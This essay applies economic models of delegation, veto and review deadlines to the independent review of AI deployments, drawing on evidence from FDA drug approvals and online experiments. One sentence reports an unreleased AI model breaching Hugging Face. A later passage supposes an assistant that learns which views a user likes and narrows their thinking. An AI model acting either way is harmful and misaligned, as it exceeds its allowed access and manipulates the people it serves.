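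Real reviewers seldom make both kinds of mistake equally often. If a reviewer stops half of the ten risky systems, society saves 20, and the reviewer could wrongly reject almost a quarter of the ninety good ones before that gain disappeared. Review also takes time and money, and a cost of 0.1 per system would lower the limit on *e* from 33% to 25%.

Choosing what to review can matter as much as reviewing it well. If a quick test could clear half of the 90 good systems before review, the reviewer would face 45 good systems and 10 risky ones. The limit on *e* would rise to about 50%, so even a reviewer who decided by coin toss would roughly match the developer. This is a strong argument for reviewing only systems that pass some threshold of capability, as long as the test doesn't also clear risky ones.

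### A veto without information

The reviewer in this example ignores what the developer knows. Suppose instead that the reviewer has no other evidence and relies on the developer's recommendations. The developer recommends all 100 systems. Their average chance of danger is 0.59%, which is below society's threshold, so a sensible reviewer approves them all and the total stays at 41. If twenty of the systems were risky, the average would be 1.08%, which is above the threshold. The reviewer would then reject them all, and the total would be 0 instead of the −8 from approving them all.

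In 1997 the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguished *formal authority*, the right to decide, from *real authority*, effective control over decisions, which depends on who has the information. A reviewer who approves whatever the developer recommends has only formal authority. Aghion and Tirole found that overload and urgency shift real authority to the subordinate, and both are likely when a small review team has a week to assess each of many models. They also found a benefit in this shift, because people show more initiative when they expect others to follow their judgement. A developer might investigate its own system more thoroughly if a good investigation usually determined the reviewer's decision.

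When a decision has only two possible answers, society loses nothing by giving the reviewer the final say, even if the reviewer knows very little. Garfagnini, Ottaviani and Norman Sørensen (2014), in *Accept or Reject?*, model a decision-maker who consults a better-informed expert who is biased towards acceptance. If the bias is small enough for the expert's advice to affect the decision, the result is the same as if the expert had decided. If the bias is larger, the decision-maker does better by keeping control and ignoring the advice. A reviewer who understood its own limits would therefore never do worse than the developer, apart from the cost of the review. The 33% limit applies to a reviewer who trusts its own judgement too much. One who knew it was wrong 40% of the time would approve all 100 systems.

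Garfagnini and colleagues find that when the decision-maker also has some evidence, asking an expert for advice and then deciding is better than handing over the decision or holding a vote in which both sides must agree. In such a vote, the expert's "yes" takes effect only if the other side agrees, so the expert can be less careful. A developer that must obtain approval after making its own decision is in much the same position as that expert.

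### How widely, as well as whether

The developer's knowledge matters more when a decision has many possible answers, such as how widely to deploy. *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) shows that a decision-maker should hand control to a better-informed agent, rather than ask for its advice, as long as their conflict of interest is not too large compared with the decision-maker's uncertainty.

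Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's 1982 model, the standard model of such advice, shows how large the difference can be. Let the best scale of deployment be a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Only the developer knows this number, and the developer always wants a scale 0.1 above it. Society's loss is the square of the distance between the chosen scale and the best one. If the developer decides, the loss is always 0.1², or 0.01.

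If a reviewer relies on the developer's word, the developer has reason to exaggerate and the reviewer has reason to discount the developer's claims. The most the developer can credibly tell the reviewer is whether the best scale is below or above 0.3. The reviewer then chooses the middle of that range, 0.15 or 0.65, and the average loss is about 0.031, three times the loss from letting the developer decide. But if the developer wanted a scale 0.3 above the best one, the loss from letting it decide would be 0.09, while a reviewer who ignored it and always chose 0.5 would lose 0.083 on average.

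Dessein also finds that it is sometimes best to give control to an intermediary. Suppose the developer wants 0.25 too much. If it decides for itself, the loss to society is 0.0625. If a reviewer who shares society's aims decides, the loss is 0.083, because that reviewer learns nothing from the developer. With a reviewer who wants 0.125 too much, the loss is only about 0.052, because the developer tells more to someone who partly shares its view. This supports choosing reviewers with some sympathy for the industry, but it assumes that they can learn what the developer knows only from the developer.

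Dessein also finds that keeping a right of veto usually makes the decision-maker worse off unless the conflict of interest is extreme, which counts directly against review. A company whose customers leave when its translation software makes mistakes has nearly the same interests as they do, so a veto over its releases would probably do more harm than good. A developer that bears a tenth or a millionth of the harm from a catastrophe is much closer to the extreme case. The worked example also assumes that deploying too widely is as bad as deploying too narrowly by the same amount, which is unreasonable when *H* is 99 times *B*.

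### A reviewer stricter than society

A society can also gain by choosing a reviewer who worries about harm more than the society itself does. Kenneth Rogoff made the best-known argument of this kind about central banks in 1985. If workers expect a government to tolerate inflation to raise employment, they demand higher wages in advance, and the country gets the inflation without the extra jobs. A central banker known to dislike inflation more than the public does can change what workers expect. But such a banker does too little about unemployment after an unexpected shock, so Rogoff's ideal banker is stricter about inflation than society is, but only by a limited amount.

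The same argument applies if developers expect a reviewer to give way. Refusing approval has serious drawbacks once a model is finished and customers are waiting for it, so a reviewer with ordinary preferences may accept safeguards that are only tolerable. A developer that foresees this has less reason to build good safeguards. If it expects a stricter reviewer, it has to prepare better ones from the start.

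How much society loses from a strict reviewer depends on how many systems are close to the threshold. In the example of 100 systems, a reviewer could weigh harm ten times as heavily as society does and still decide every case correctly, because the good systems are so much safer than the risky ones. If the ninety good systems had a 0.5% chance of danger instead of 0.1%, a reviewer who weighed harm only three times as heavily would reject them all, and society would lose 45.

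Rogoff's strict reviewer helps when society cannot make its own threats believable, while Dessein's intermediary, which is sympathetic to the developer, helps when society cannot get the developer's information. The case for strictness is stronger if the reviewer can see the developer's test results and internal documents for itself, because it then depends less on the developer's goodwill.

### Promises a developer can take back

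A company can promise in advance to hold back any system that lacks adequate safeguards, but the same company later decides whether to keep that promise. By then, pausing is expensive, rivals may be ahead, and a pause would mostly prevent harm to other people.

*Informal Authority in Organizations* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 1999) analyses a similar problem inside firms. A boss can promise to approve a subordinate's decisions but keeps the power to overrule them, so the subordinate's authority lasts only as long as the boss finds the promise worth keeping. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is in the subordinate's position, since the company's leadership can decide without it.

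A company's promise to hold back a release is partly believable because breaking it would damage the company's reputation. Suppose a reputation for restraint earns the company 1 unit a year, and the company values each year's earnings at 90% of the previous year's. Starting next year, the reputation is worth 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9 units. The company will give up a release that would earn it 5 units to protect that reputation, but not one that would earn it 50. Its promise is therefore least reliable for the most valuable systems, which are often the most capable.

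Anthropic's pledge to pause development when safeguards fell short was a promise of this kind, and the company removed it in February 2026 without needing anyone's permission. The change may have been right, because a company may learn that an old rule was badly designed, and a pause by one developer achieves little if the others continue. But anyone who had relied on the pledge had no way to hold Anthropic to it. If an independent reviewer had held a veto over the same condition, Anthropic would have had to persuade the reviewer that the rule should change.

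Companies often revise their frameworks without listing what they have changed. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected the public safety frameworks of twelve developers and traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions by seven of them. For each material change, such as a new threshold or a weaker obligation, he checked whether readers would learn of it from the company's own account of the revision. Companies had published accounts of eight of the revisions, and those eight revisions contained 392 material changes. In their accounts, the companies did not specifically identify 64% of these changes, and for 30% of the changes they did not mention even the general type.

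Of 306 material changes to existing commitments in the frameworks, 230 weakened a commitment, removed it, or moved it to another document. Companies did not identify 70% of these changes, compared with 52% of the changes that strengthened a commitment. For example, Google DeepMind had defined one threshold partly by a doubling in the pace of AI research. It later dropped that figure while announcing that it had "sharpened" its capability levels. An early version of OpenAI's framework committed the company to keep enabling research access for outsiders and governments. The next version kept only a discretionary clause on third-party evaluation, and OpenAI left this out of its twelve-item list of changes.

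Of the 86 material changes in Anthropic's February 2026 revision, 56 weakened, removed or relocated a commitment, four strengthened one, and 26 were additions. Anthropic explained at length why it was loosening commitments it had made unilaterally, but it did not specifically identify 58 of the changes. It also did not publish a marked-up text, although it had for other revisions.

These figures call for some caution because language models did much of the coding and all of the repeat checks, and Zhu was the only human who coded the changes. The models disagreed fairly often about whether an account had identified a change fully or only in general terms, which is why the lower figure of 30% matters. Zhu also stresses that an unlisted change is not evidence of an intention to hide it. The finding that most changes weaken the frameworks is firmer, since three quarters still do when he excludes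 those that moved a commitment elsewhere.

A reviewer who checks releases against the developer's current framework would accept all these changes without noticing because, as Zhu points out, reading only the latest text makes every silent change the new starting point. Review works as a commitment only if it covers changes to the standard as well as the releases judged by it. California's SB-53 requires a company to publish its reasons within 30 days of a material change. Zhu proposes also requiring the company to list each change and its direction, which would make weakening visible but would not prevent it.

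A public reviewer can break promises too. A new government may replace the reviewer's leaders, or the reviewer may relax a standard when a popular product is waiting for approval. The advantage of an outside reviewer is that the developer cannot relax the standard alone, and the people who can relax it do not profit from the release.

### Testing until the answer is yes

So far we have assumed that the developer loses the final decision but otherwise behaves as before. In practice it will adapt, most obviously in the tests it runs. Henry and Ottaviani (2019), in *Research and the Approval Process*, model an applicant, such as a pharmaceutical company, that pays for research to persuade an evaluator to approve a product. The applicant gains from approval whether or not the product is good. All results are public, so the applicant cannot hide any, but it can choose when to stop the research.

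If the reviewer must give a final decision whenever the developer asks for one, the developer tests until the evidence is just good enough for approval and then stops. Suppose there are 1,000 systems, each with a 5% chance of being dangerous, and the reviewer approves any system whose chance of danger has fallen to 1%. In the limiting case where testing is free and instant, developers obtain approval for all 950 safe systems and about ten of the 50 dangerous ones. If each safe system brings a benefit of 1, the total benefit of 950 equals the harm from the ten dangerous systems. Review has prevented the loss of 4,000 that deploying everything would have caused, but it has produced none of the gain of 950 that full testing would have brought.

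The evaluator can respond by demanding more research. This reduces false approvals, but the applicant, who pays for the research, abandons some good products it would otherwise have kept testing. If the evaluator instead commits in advance to a somewhat easier standard, the applicant keeps working. Henry and Ottaviani prove that this commitment leaves both sides better off than when the evaluator can always ask for more research.

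When research is free and delay does no damage, society does better if the evaluator, not the applicant, decides when testing ends, because the evaluator can insist on complete information. If research costs enough or delay does enough damage, society does better with the applicant in control, even though more bad products get through. The evaluator in this comparison represents only consumers. It doesn't pay for the tests or count the applicant's profits, so it demands too much testing.

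That result is a serious warning about a reviewer who can demand endless tests at someone else's expense, but it is less of an argument against a reviewer who considers the cost of testing or pays part of it. Henry and Ottaviani also find that an approver who weighs both sides' interests should sometimes set a tougher standard to discourage wasteful research. If this approver cannot commit to a standard, it can sometimes gain by delegating the decision to a stricter evaluator who represents only consumers, much as in Rogoff's argument.

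A developer that can hide test results can mislead a reviewer more easily. Suppose a test detects a danger 80% of the time, and a developer runs it five times on a dangerous system, with independent results. The chance of at least one clean result is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. If the developer submits only a clean result, the dangerous system passes about two times out of three instead of one time out of five.

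A 2014 draft of Henry and Ottaviani's *Research and the Approval Process* models an applicant that can misreport its evidence but risks a penalty that grows with the size of the lie. The draft mentions the drug company Merck, which paid more than $4.8 billion to settle complaints about its painkiller Vioxx after allegations that it had withheld evidence of harm. In the model, the applicant always exaggerates, but the regulator knows by how much and corrects for it. To do this, the regulator must know the applicant's costs and motives well enough to work out when the applicant would have stopped testing, and nobody knows that much about an AI developer. The 2019 paper suggests a more practical remedy, because it finds that private research leads to the same outcome as public research if the applicant can prove what it found and the evaluator can see how long the research lasted. A record of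 every test, including those the developer abandoned, would serve this purpose.

### Less checking because someone else will check

A developer also has less reason to look for faults when a reviewer would catch them. Suppose a system has a 5% chance of being dangerous, and releasing it would cost the developer 9.9 if it were. An internal check that finds half of all dangers is worth 0.05 × 0.5 × 9.9, or about 0.25, to the developer. If the check costs 0.15, the developer runs it, and it misses half of the dangerous systems.

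With a reviewer who stops 45% of dangerous systems, the internal check is worth only 0.14 to the developer, so the developer drops it and 55% of dangerous systems get through. This is slightly worse than having no reviewer. A reviewer who stopped 80% would also lead the developer to drop its check, but only 20% would get through. The danger therefore comes from a mediocre reviewer whom developers trust enough to drop their own checks.

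The same problem affects a developer's staff. In *Washed Out by the Crowd?*, a preliminary draft in economic theory, Ye (2026) asks how an organisation can reward an analyst for careful work when later reviewers may correct the analyst's report. Let *S* be the chance that review keeps a correct first report, and *R* the chance that it corrects a mistaken one. If care raises the chance of a correct first report by Δ, it raises the chance of a correct final decision by only Δ(*S* − *R*).

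Better review improves the final decision but makes it harder to tell from the outcome whether the first team did its job. Suppose care raises a safety team's accuracy from 60% to 80%, and later review preserves 95% of correct reports. If review repairs 10% of mistakes, the team's care raises the chance of a correct final decision by 17 percentage points. If review repairs 80%, care raises that chance by only 3 points, and a bonus for good outcomes would have to be nearly six times as large to give the team the same incentive to take care.

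Ye's alternative is to reward agreement between the first report and the final one. Care raises the chance of agreement by Δ(*S* + *R* − 1), which is 15 percentage points when review repairs 80% of mistakes but only 1 point when it repairs 10%. Agreement is the better measure when review repairs at least half of all mistakes. Staff rewarded for agreement may write what they think the reviewer wants to hear, an obvious problem that the model rules out. If the truth eventually comes out, rewarding a correct first report works better than either method. A reviewer could make this possible by requiring the developer to record its own assessment, with probabilities, before the outside review begins.

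### Moving to where the reviewer is not

If review covers only public release, a developer can keep a rejected system and use it internally. Suppose internal use alone brings 40% of a system's benefit and causes 60% of its possible harm. A developer that bears a tenth of the harm still gains from using each of the ten risky systems internally, though society loses 2.59 on each. Even perfect review of public releases then yields a total of 55 instead of 81, and the highest error rate at which review helps falls from 33% to 22%. The breach of Hugging Face by an unreleased OpenAI model suggests that internal use can cause considerable harm.

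Reviewing internal use as well would close this gap, but would mean assessing many more systems, at an earlier stage and with less evidence. A developer's staff also start and stop using experimental models all the time, so a reviewer who had to approve each use would be overloaded. It would be more sensible to require approval when a model first gains a dangerous capability or wide access to other systems.

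Rivals outside the review can also weaken the case for blocking a system. Suppose a system has a 5% chance of being dangerous and is worth −4 to society. If the reviewer blocks it, there is a probability *r* that a rival in another country responds by deploying a system that has a 7% chance of being dangerous and is worth −6. Blocking is still better if 6*r* is less than 4, that is, if *r* is below two thirds. This probability covers only deployments caused by the block, because a rival that would have deployed anyway gives the reviewer no reason to approve a second dangerous system.

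Developers have an interest in claiming that *r* is high, and a reviewer has few ways to check what a foreign company would do. If the reviewer always accepts the claim, the review stops restraining anyone, but if it always rejects the claim, it will sometimes replace a fairly careful developer with a less careful one. Extending the review to more competitors reduces both risks. In the meantime, the reviewer can ask for evidence such as the rival's published results or announced release dates.

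## How does the reviewer's time horizon change the decision?

Even an independent reviewer who counts the harm to everyone can approve the same premature deployment the developer would have chosen, if the harm is latent and the reviewer looks only a year or two ahead.

### A harm that begins after two years

An invented example shows how this happens. It leaves out discounting, which gives later years less weight. A system brings society a benefit of 1 for each quarter of a year that people use it, but it has a 5% chance of being dangerous. A dangerous system does no harm for eight quarters, then causes a harm of 40 every quarter permanently, because nobody can recall it. A two-quarter test would be certain to reveal the danger.

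Suppose the reviewer counts the next *T* quarters, where *T* is at least 8. If the reviewer approves the system at once, the benefit is *T*, and the expected harm is 5% of 40, or 2, for each quarter after the eighth. The total is

*T* − 2(*T* − 8) = 16 − *T*

If the reviewer asks for the test first, society loses two quarters of use and then has a 95% chance of getting a safe system, which is worth

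0.95(*T* − 2)

Deploying now and testing have equal expected value at a time horizon of about 9.2 quarters. A reviewer who looks eight quarters ahead expects 8 from deploying now and 5.7 from testing, so they approve deployment at once. A reviewer who looks 24 quarters ahead expects −8 from deploying now and 20.9 from testing, so they choose testing. Both reviewers have the same evidence, and neither works for the developer.

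The delay before the harm begins matters only relative to the reviewer's horizon. If the harm began after four quarters instead of eight, the reviewer with the eight-quarter horizon would expect 0 from deploying now and would also choose the test.

### Counting all the harm and looking far enough ahead

A developer that bears 5% of the harm has another reason to skip the test. The table gives the value of deploying now, followed by the value of testing first, for four decision-makers.

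| | Looks 8 quarters ahead | Looks 24 quarters ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Counts 5% of the harm | 8 against 5.7: deploys | 22.4 against 20.9: deploys |
| Counts all the harm | 8 against 5.7: deploys | −8 against 20.9: tests |

Only the reviewer who counts all the harm and looks far ahead asks for the test. Moving the decision from a short-sighted developer to a short-sighted reviewer adds the cost of the review but doesn't change the outcome. Persuading the developer to think six years ahead doesn't change it either if other people still bear 95% of the harm.

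More generally, a decision-maker who counts a share *s* of the harm prefers the test once

*T* > (16*s* + 1.9) / (2*s* − 0.05)

| Share of the harm counted | Tests first if the horizon is longer than |
|---|---|
| 100% | 9.2 quarters |
| 50% | 10.4 quarters |
| 20% | 14.6 quarters |
| 10% | 23.3 quarters |
| 5% | 54 quarters |
| 2.5% or less | No horizon is long enough |

A developer that counts half the harm needs to look only slightly further ahead than a reviewer who counts all of it. If it counts 5%, it needs a horizon of more than 13 years. If it counts 2.5%, the expected harm it counts is too small to justify losing two quarters of revenue, however far ahead it looks. Lengthening a developer's horizon is therefore a reasonable remedy for ordinary product faults, where customers and courts make the developer pay for much of the damage, but a poor remedy for catastrophes.

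### Why a longer horizon is not always stricter

Now suppose a dangerous system causes a single loss of 400 in quarter 8 and then continues to provide its benefit of 1 per quarter. The expected loss is 5% of 400, or 20. If the reviewer can only approve or refuse, approval is worth *T* to a reviewer whose horizon ends before quarter 8, and *T* − 20 to one whose horizon includes it.

| Horizon | Value of approval | Decision |
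|---|---|---|
| 6 quarters | 6 | Approve |
| 12 quarters | −8 | Refuse |
| 24 quarters | 4 | Approve |

When the harm is a single loss, reviewers approve if they look less than 8 quarters ahead, refuse if they look between 8 and 20, and approve again beyond 20, because by then the lasting benefit has outgrown the loss. When the harm is a permanent 40 a quarter, looking further ahead always makes approval less attractive. Whether a longer horizon makes a reviewer stricter therefore depends on whether the harm or the benefit lasts longer.

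For AI models the benefit often ends first, since developers replace their models every year or so. If a better model replaced this one after 12 quarters, the total would stay at −8 however far ahead the reviewer looked. The harm might outlast the model, for example if someone had used it to design a weapon.

Testing is still better than immediate approval in most of these cases. If the two-quarter test is available, a reviewer with a horizon of 8 to 362 quarters (about 2 to 90 years) should use it. The far-sighted reviewer's approval is the better of two bad options, so it isn't a reason to skip the test.

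A short horizon can also lead a reviewer to reject a worthwhile system. A hospital that adopts an AI system might lose 1 unit of value a quarter for two years while its staff learn to use it and correct its mistakes, and then gain 2 units a quarter. The total becomes positive only after 12 quarters, so a reviewer with an eight-quarter horizon would reject a system that is worth 24 units over six years.

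### What waiting is worth

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied irreversible decisions, such as whether to build on a natural area that nobody could later restore. The usual rule was to build if the expected benefits exceeded the expected costs. Arrow and Fisher showed that following this rule leads to too much building when better information will arrive later, because a decision-maker who waits can use that information and still build later if the project looks worthwhile. This holds even for a decision-maker who does not mind risk.

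In the example with permanent harm, a reviewer who looks 12 quarters ahead expects a value of 4 from deploying now and zero from refusing, so an ordinary comparison of benefits and harms supports approval. But testing first has an expected value of 9.5. The extra 5.5 is the option value of waiting, which the reviewer loses by asking only whether the system does more good than harm. The same mistake is possible at every horizon between 9.2 and 16 quarters. Acemoglu and Lensman's case for slow adoption rests on similar reasoning.

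A developer that can withdraw the system can skip the test only if it acts quickly. If it could withdraw a dangerous system after one quarter of harm, deploying now would be worth 21.25 over 24 quarters, slightly more than the 20.9 from testing. If withdrawal took two quarters, deploying now would be worth 19.3 and testing would be better again. A developer that argues for early release on the grounds that it can always switch the model off should therefore be able to show how quickly it would notice the harm and act.

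Waiting also has value only if the information is good enough to change the decision. Suppose the two-quarter test detects only some dangerous systems. A reviewer who looks 24 quarters ahead should approve after a clean result if the test detects at least about 22% of dangerous systems, and otherwise should refuse. For a reviewer with no limit on the horizon, the minimum rises to about 51%, because a missed danger would do harm forever. A reviewer who looks further ahead therefore needs a better test, and without one will refuse many harmless systems.

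### What discounting adds

A fixed horizon gives full weight to the last quarter inside it and none to the next. Discounting reduces the weight gradually over time. At 4% a year, a harm two years away keeps about 92% of its weight, and one fifty years away keeps about 14%.

In the example, a reviewer with no fixed horizon would deploy immediately only if they gave each quarter less than about 81% of the weight of the quarter before. A harm one year away would then count less than half as much as an immediate one. A cutoff, such as the end of a contract, can explain why a reviewer would ignore harm that begins in two years, but an ordinary discount rate cannot, because governments usually discount by only a few per cent a year.

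The discount rate matters far more for harms that are decades away than for harms that are near. A loss of 100 in fifty years counts as 14 at a rate of 4% and as 61 at a rate of 1%. Discounting makes sense to the extent that people may find a remedy in the meantime, or that they will be richer and better able to bear the loss. It is much harder to justify when the only reason is that somebody else will be in charge by then.

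### What shortens a reviewer's horizon

A reviewer may want to protect the public for decades and still work under rules that reward a shorter view, such as a fixed term of office. Suppose a reviewer serves for four years and counts only what happens in that time. Early in the term, the reviewer would prefer the test in the example, but after almost seven quarters, fewer than 9.2 remain and the reviewer would approve the same system at once. Members of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group serve one-year terms, so a member who thought this way would never ask for the test. An outside assessor whose contract is up for renewal every year has a similar incentive.

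Limits on legal liability can have the same effect on a developer or its insurer. If the law bars claims made more than two years after a release, neither pays for damage that starts in the ninth quarter, and the insurer has no financial reason to require a test for it.

Review deadlines work differently because they penalize delay immediately. In the example, a reviewer who looks ten quarters ahead values testing at only 1.6 more than deploying now. A penalty of 2 for missing a deadline would change that reviewer's decision, but a reviewer who looks 24 quarters ahead would change theirs only if the penalty were almost 29. A deadline is therefore most likely to do damage when the reviewer's horizon is already short.

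A short test can limit a reviewer to a short horizon even when the reviewer wants a longer one. Watching users for two quarters would not reveal a harm that starts in the ninth quarter. The test in the example works only because it detects the danger before it causes harm, just as an engineer can find a crack in a bridge before the bridge fails.

### Drug reviewers and their deadlines

These arguments are theoretical, and by late 2026 no published study appeared to have given reviewers of AI systems different horizons and compared their decisions. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) simulates a regulator that can order an audit or fine an AI company each month, but the regulator's instructions are the same in every run. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) models how long defenders should have access to a new AI system before its wider release, and finds that a laboratory may choose too short a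 period because it considers its own cost of delay. The model's horizon is fixed at one release cycle.

The nearest evidence from real reviewers comes from American drug regulation, though it concerns review deadlines rather than how many years ahead reviewers consider. For two decades before 1992, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had no time limit for reviewing a new drug. In 1992 Congress let it charge companies fees, which paid for more staff, and set targets in return. The FDA had six months to review "priority" drugs, which improve significantly on existing treatments or have no satisfactory alternative, and twelve months to review others. Congress cut the twelve months to ten in 1997. The FDA had to complete 90% of reviews on time or it could lose tens of millions of dollars in fees.

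In 2008 Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that drugs approved just before these deadlines later had more safety problems. FDA officials disputed the analysis, and the journal published a correction. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues returned to the question in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012), using data covering a longer period.

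They first examined when the FDA approved 1,034 new drugs between 1950 and 2008. For each month of a review, they estimated how likely a drug not yet approved was to win approval that month. Under the six-month deadline, the rate of approval for priority drugs was about eight times as high in the sixth month as in the fourth, and by the eighth month it had fallen to about a twelfth of its peak. There was no such peak before 1992. When the deadline for other drugs moved from twelve months to ten, the peak moved with it.

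They then compared drugs that the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times, using a sample of 337 drugs approved between 1993 and 2007. They adjusted for the disease each drug treated, its priority status, its novelty, the year of submission and the company's experience. A black-box warning is a prominent safety warning on a drug's label. The intervals in the table are calculated from the published standard errors.

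| Later event | Odds compared with other drugs | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| New black-box warning | 3.3 times as high | 1.2 to 8.7 |
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 6.9 times as high | 1.5 to 32 |
| Some dosage forms discontinued | 1.5 times as high | 0.8 to 2.9 |

Drugs approved near a deadline also led to more safety alerts. Few drugs have such serious problems, so the confidence intervals are wide and the sevenfold difference in withdrawals is a very imprecise estimate.

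Carpenter and colleagues attribute the pattern partly to how soon the agency would suffer for each kind of mistake. Everyone can see a missed deadline, and the agency soon loses money as a result. The damage from a poor decision is uncertain, hard to measure and slow to appear. In a 2003 government survey, FDA staff complained of too little time to discuss applications and said they rushed to finish drug labels at the end of a review. Carpenter and colleagues also found that the agency consulted its outside advisory committees less often about drugs subject to the deadlines.

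However, a difficult drug may take longer to review and may also be more likely to cause trouble later. Deadline approvals would then look worse even if the deadlines had done no harm. Carpenter and colleagues tried to account for this by matching similar drugs and by comparing deadline approvals with approvals at the same stage of review before 1992. They found similar results, but acknowledge that no such method can rule out every hidden difference.

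Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli argue in *Time Enough for Safety* that the 2012 analysis omits obvious alternative explanations and contains several clear data errors. After correcting the data and adding other factors, they find that the link between deadlines and safety problems is neither robust nor statistically significant. Nardinelli was one of the FDA officials who had challenged the 2008 paper, so he had expert knowledge of the agency's data and an institutional interest in the answer.

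Surges in drug approvals also give the deadline argument some support. A research brief from the Cato Institute (2021), an American think tank, examines these surges, such as the one each December. Drugs approved during them had different records of adverse effects from other drugs, even after the researchers allowed for the disease, the size of the market and priority status. Drugs approved in December also did not appear to be more complicated or novel than others, which makes the difficulty of the drugs a less convincing explanation. However, December approvals are not the same as approvals under a legal deadline.

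A later survey of this research, *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, describes the connection between deadlines and safety as a "potential link", which is about as much as the evidence supports. The deadlines clearly changed when the FDA made decisions, and they may have made some of those decisions worse. Because the studies cover only approved drugs, they cannot show whether the deadlines changed how many good drugs the agency rejected. Carpenter and colleagues accept that the deadlines may have done more good than harm, since patients received effective drugs sooner.

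### When a short experiment predicts the long run

Online companies have more direct evidence on whether a short test can predict a long-run effect. In a typical experiment, the company shows a new feature to a random group of users and compares them with everyone else. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports what 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities agreed about such experiments at a one-day workshop. The tests usually last three days to three months. The companies care most about results over a quarter or a year but seldom wait that long to decide.

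The participants thought that effects rarely change direction over time. A review of 200 experiments at Netflix found that a decision made after two weeks would have matched one made after two months in 95% of cases. Researchers at Microsoft found no experiment in which a statistically significant effect later became significant in the opposite direction. These findings are a real objection to demanding long trials of every product, because if most effects keep the same direction, a company learns most of what it needs in a few weeks and its users get improvements sooner.

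Several exceptions involve the quality of what people see. Facebook gave one group of users a feed with fewer of the filters that demote poor content such as clickbait. After a month these users were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube demoted videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style, watch time fell by 0.5% after three weeks, but it had recovered after three months and later exceeded the comparison group's. In both cases, a two-week test would have favoured the wrong choice.

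An effect can also grow without changing direction. At Pandora, a music service, the effects of showing more or fewer advertisements could be more than twice as large after a year as after two months. A company may only need to know that an effect is negative, but a safety reviewer deciding whether a harm is tolerable also needs to know its size.

The reassuring figures may miss some reversals, because few companies run experiments long enough to find one, and two months is a short time to look. The experiments also measure business results such as visits and revenue, but people can keep using a product every day while it makes them less safe. Sigerson and colleagues say that a measure's short-run value may predict its long-run value poorly when a company launches a new product or makes a radical change. Releasing a much more capable AI model is closer to that case than to changing the colour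 of a button.

Even a 95% success rate may be too low for a safety decision. Suppose 20 launches pass a short test, and 19 of them turn out well and bring a benefit of 1 each. If the other launch causes harm greater than 19, society would have been better off without any of them.

### Harm that builds up with use

Some AI systems may do harm that no single output reveals. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) describes a hypothetical user who repeatedly asks an assistant whether a quarrel proves that other people cannot be trusted. Each reply is sympathetic, plausible and within the rules. But over many conversations, the assistant may learn which explanations the user likes and make other views harder for the user to consider. A reviewer who checked the replies one at a time would approve all of them.

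Li and colleagues give several reasons why reviewers overlook such harm. There is no single event to investigate. If a lonely person uses an assistant heavily, it may be hard to tell whether the use caused the loneliness or the reverse. Researchers must also choose how long to watch people and which changes to count as harm, and an average can hide a group that is doing badly. These difficulties are good reasons to follow users over time, but they don't show that any harm exists. Li and colleagues say their example is not evidence that assistants affect people this way, and they mention research in which AI companions briefly reduced loneliness.

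*Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (2026) models one way such harm could develop. A person can do a task alone or hand it to an AI system. Handing it over improves the results at first, but the person's skill declines through lack of practice, and relying on the AI can eventually lead to worse results than never having used it. In the model, this lasting disadvantage begins at the "final crossing time". A test that ends before then may record only the improvement.

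A better AI system can delay this moment considerably, because a person who never uses AI needs longer to become better than a highly capable system. The model therefore implies that more capable systems may need longer trials, just when competition is pushing developers to release them faster. This result is derived from assumptions about learning and forgetting, not from measurements of real workers. It also suggests that a reviewer could shorten the wait by regularly giving users tasks to do without AI, to check whether their skill is declining well before their overall results get worse.

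If no early sign of the harm exists, the reviewer can still begin with a limited trial, as Guerreiro and colleagues propose. In the earlier example, the system starts to cause harm of 40 a quarter after eight quarters. If no laboratory test can reveal the danger, the reviewer's choice without a trial is between deploying to everyone, which is worth −8 over 24 quarters, and refusing, which is worth 0. If the reviewer instead gives the system to a tenth of the intended users for nine quarters, and extends it to everyone only if no harm has appeared, the expected value is about 12. This assumes that the harm is proportional to the number of users.

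### Naming the horizon when weights are published

The horizon can also change which group seems to gain most from a release. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models the choice between publishing a model's weights and restricting access. Restriction delays only people who cannot get a comparable model elsewhere. A well-funded attacker might steal one or use a foreign release, while the volunteers who maintain much of the world's software might have to wait. Commey proposes that reviewers estimate how much capability a release would add for each group "over a stated horizon".

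Suppose a group gets a substitute at an average rate λ per year, so that its chance of still lacking one after *t* years is *e*^(−λ*t*). If the released model would increase the group's capability by *q*, the release adds

*q* × *e*^(−λ*t*)

to the capability the group can expect to have at that date. In Commey's illustrative values, sophisticated attackers have *q* = 1.10 and λ = 0.95, while defenders have *q* = 0.95 and λ = 0.70. The average wait for a substitute is then about 1.05 years for attackers and 1.43 years for defenders. Putting these values into the formula gives the following results.

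| Date considered | Added for attackers | Added for defenders |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months after release | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| 1 year after release | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| 3 years after release | 0.06 | 0.12 |

The release adds more to attackers' capability than to defenders' at any point in the first seven months, and more to defenders' after that. Two reviewers who agreed on every number could disagree about whom the release helps more if one looked at the end of the quarter and the other at the end of the year. By the third year it makes little difference to either group, since most of them would have found a substitute anyway. The formula is not enough to decide whether to publish, because a unit of capability may do more harm in an attacker's hands than good in a defender's. Opportunists with few skills and little money may never find a substitute, in which case the release has its full effect on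 them at every horizon.

Commey's full model compares four policies. The developer can keep access restricted, give selected defenders a head start before publishing, publish at once with safeguards, or publish with almost none. With the illustrative values, a head start of 1.72 years is best and immediate publication with safeguards is a close second. But a head start helps only if defenders finish their preparations before attackers find a substitute. In one of Commey's examples, where defenders are slow and attackers are fast, a one-year head start gives only an 11% chance of that, and even an unlimited one would give at most about 11%.

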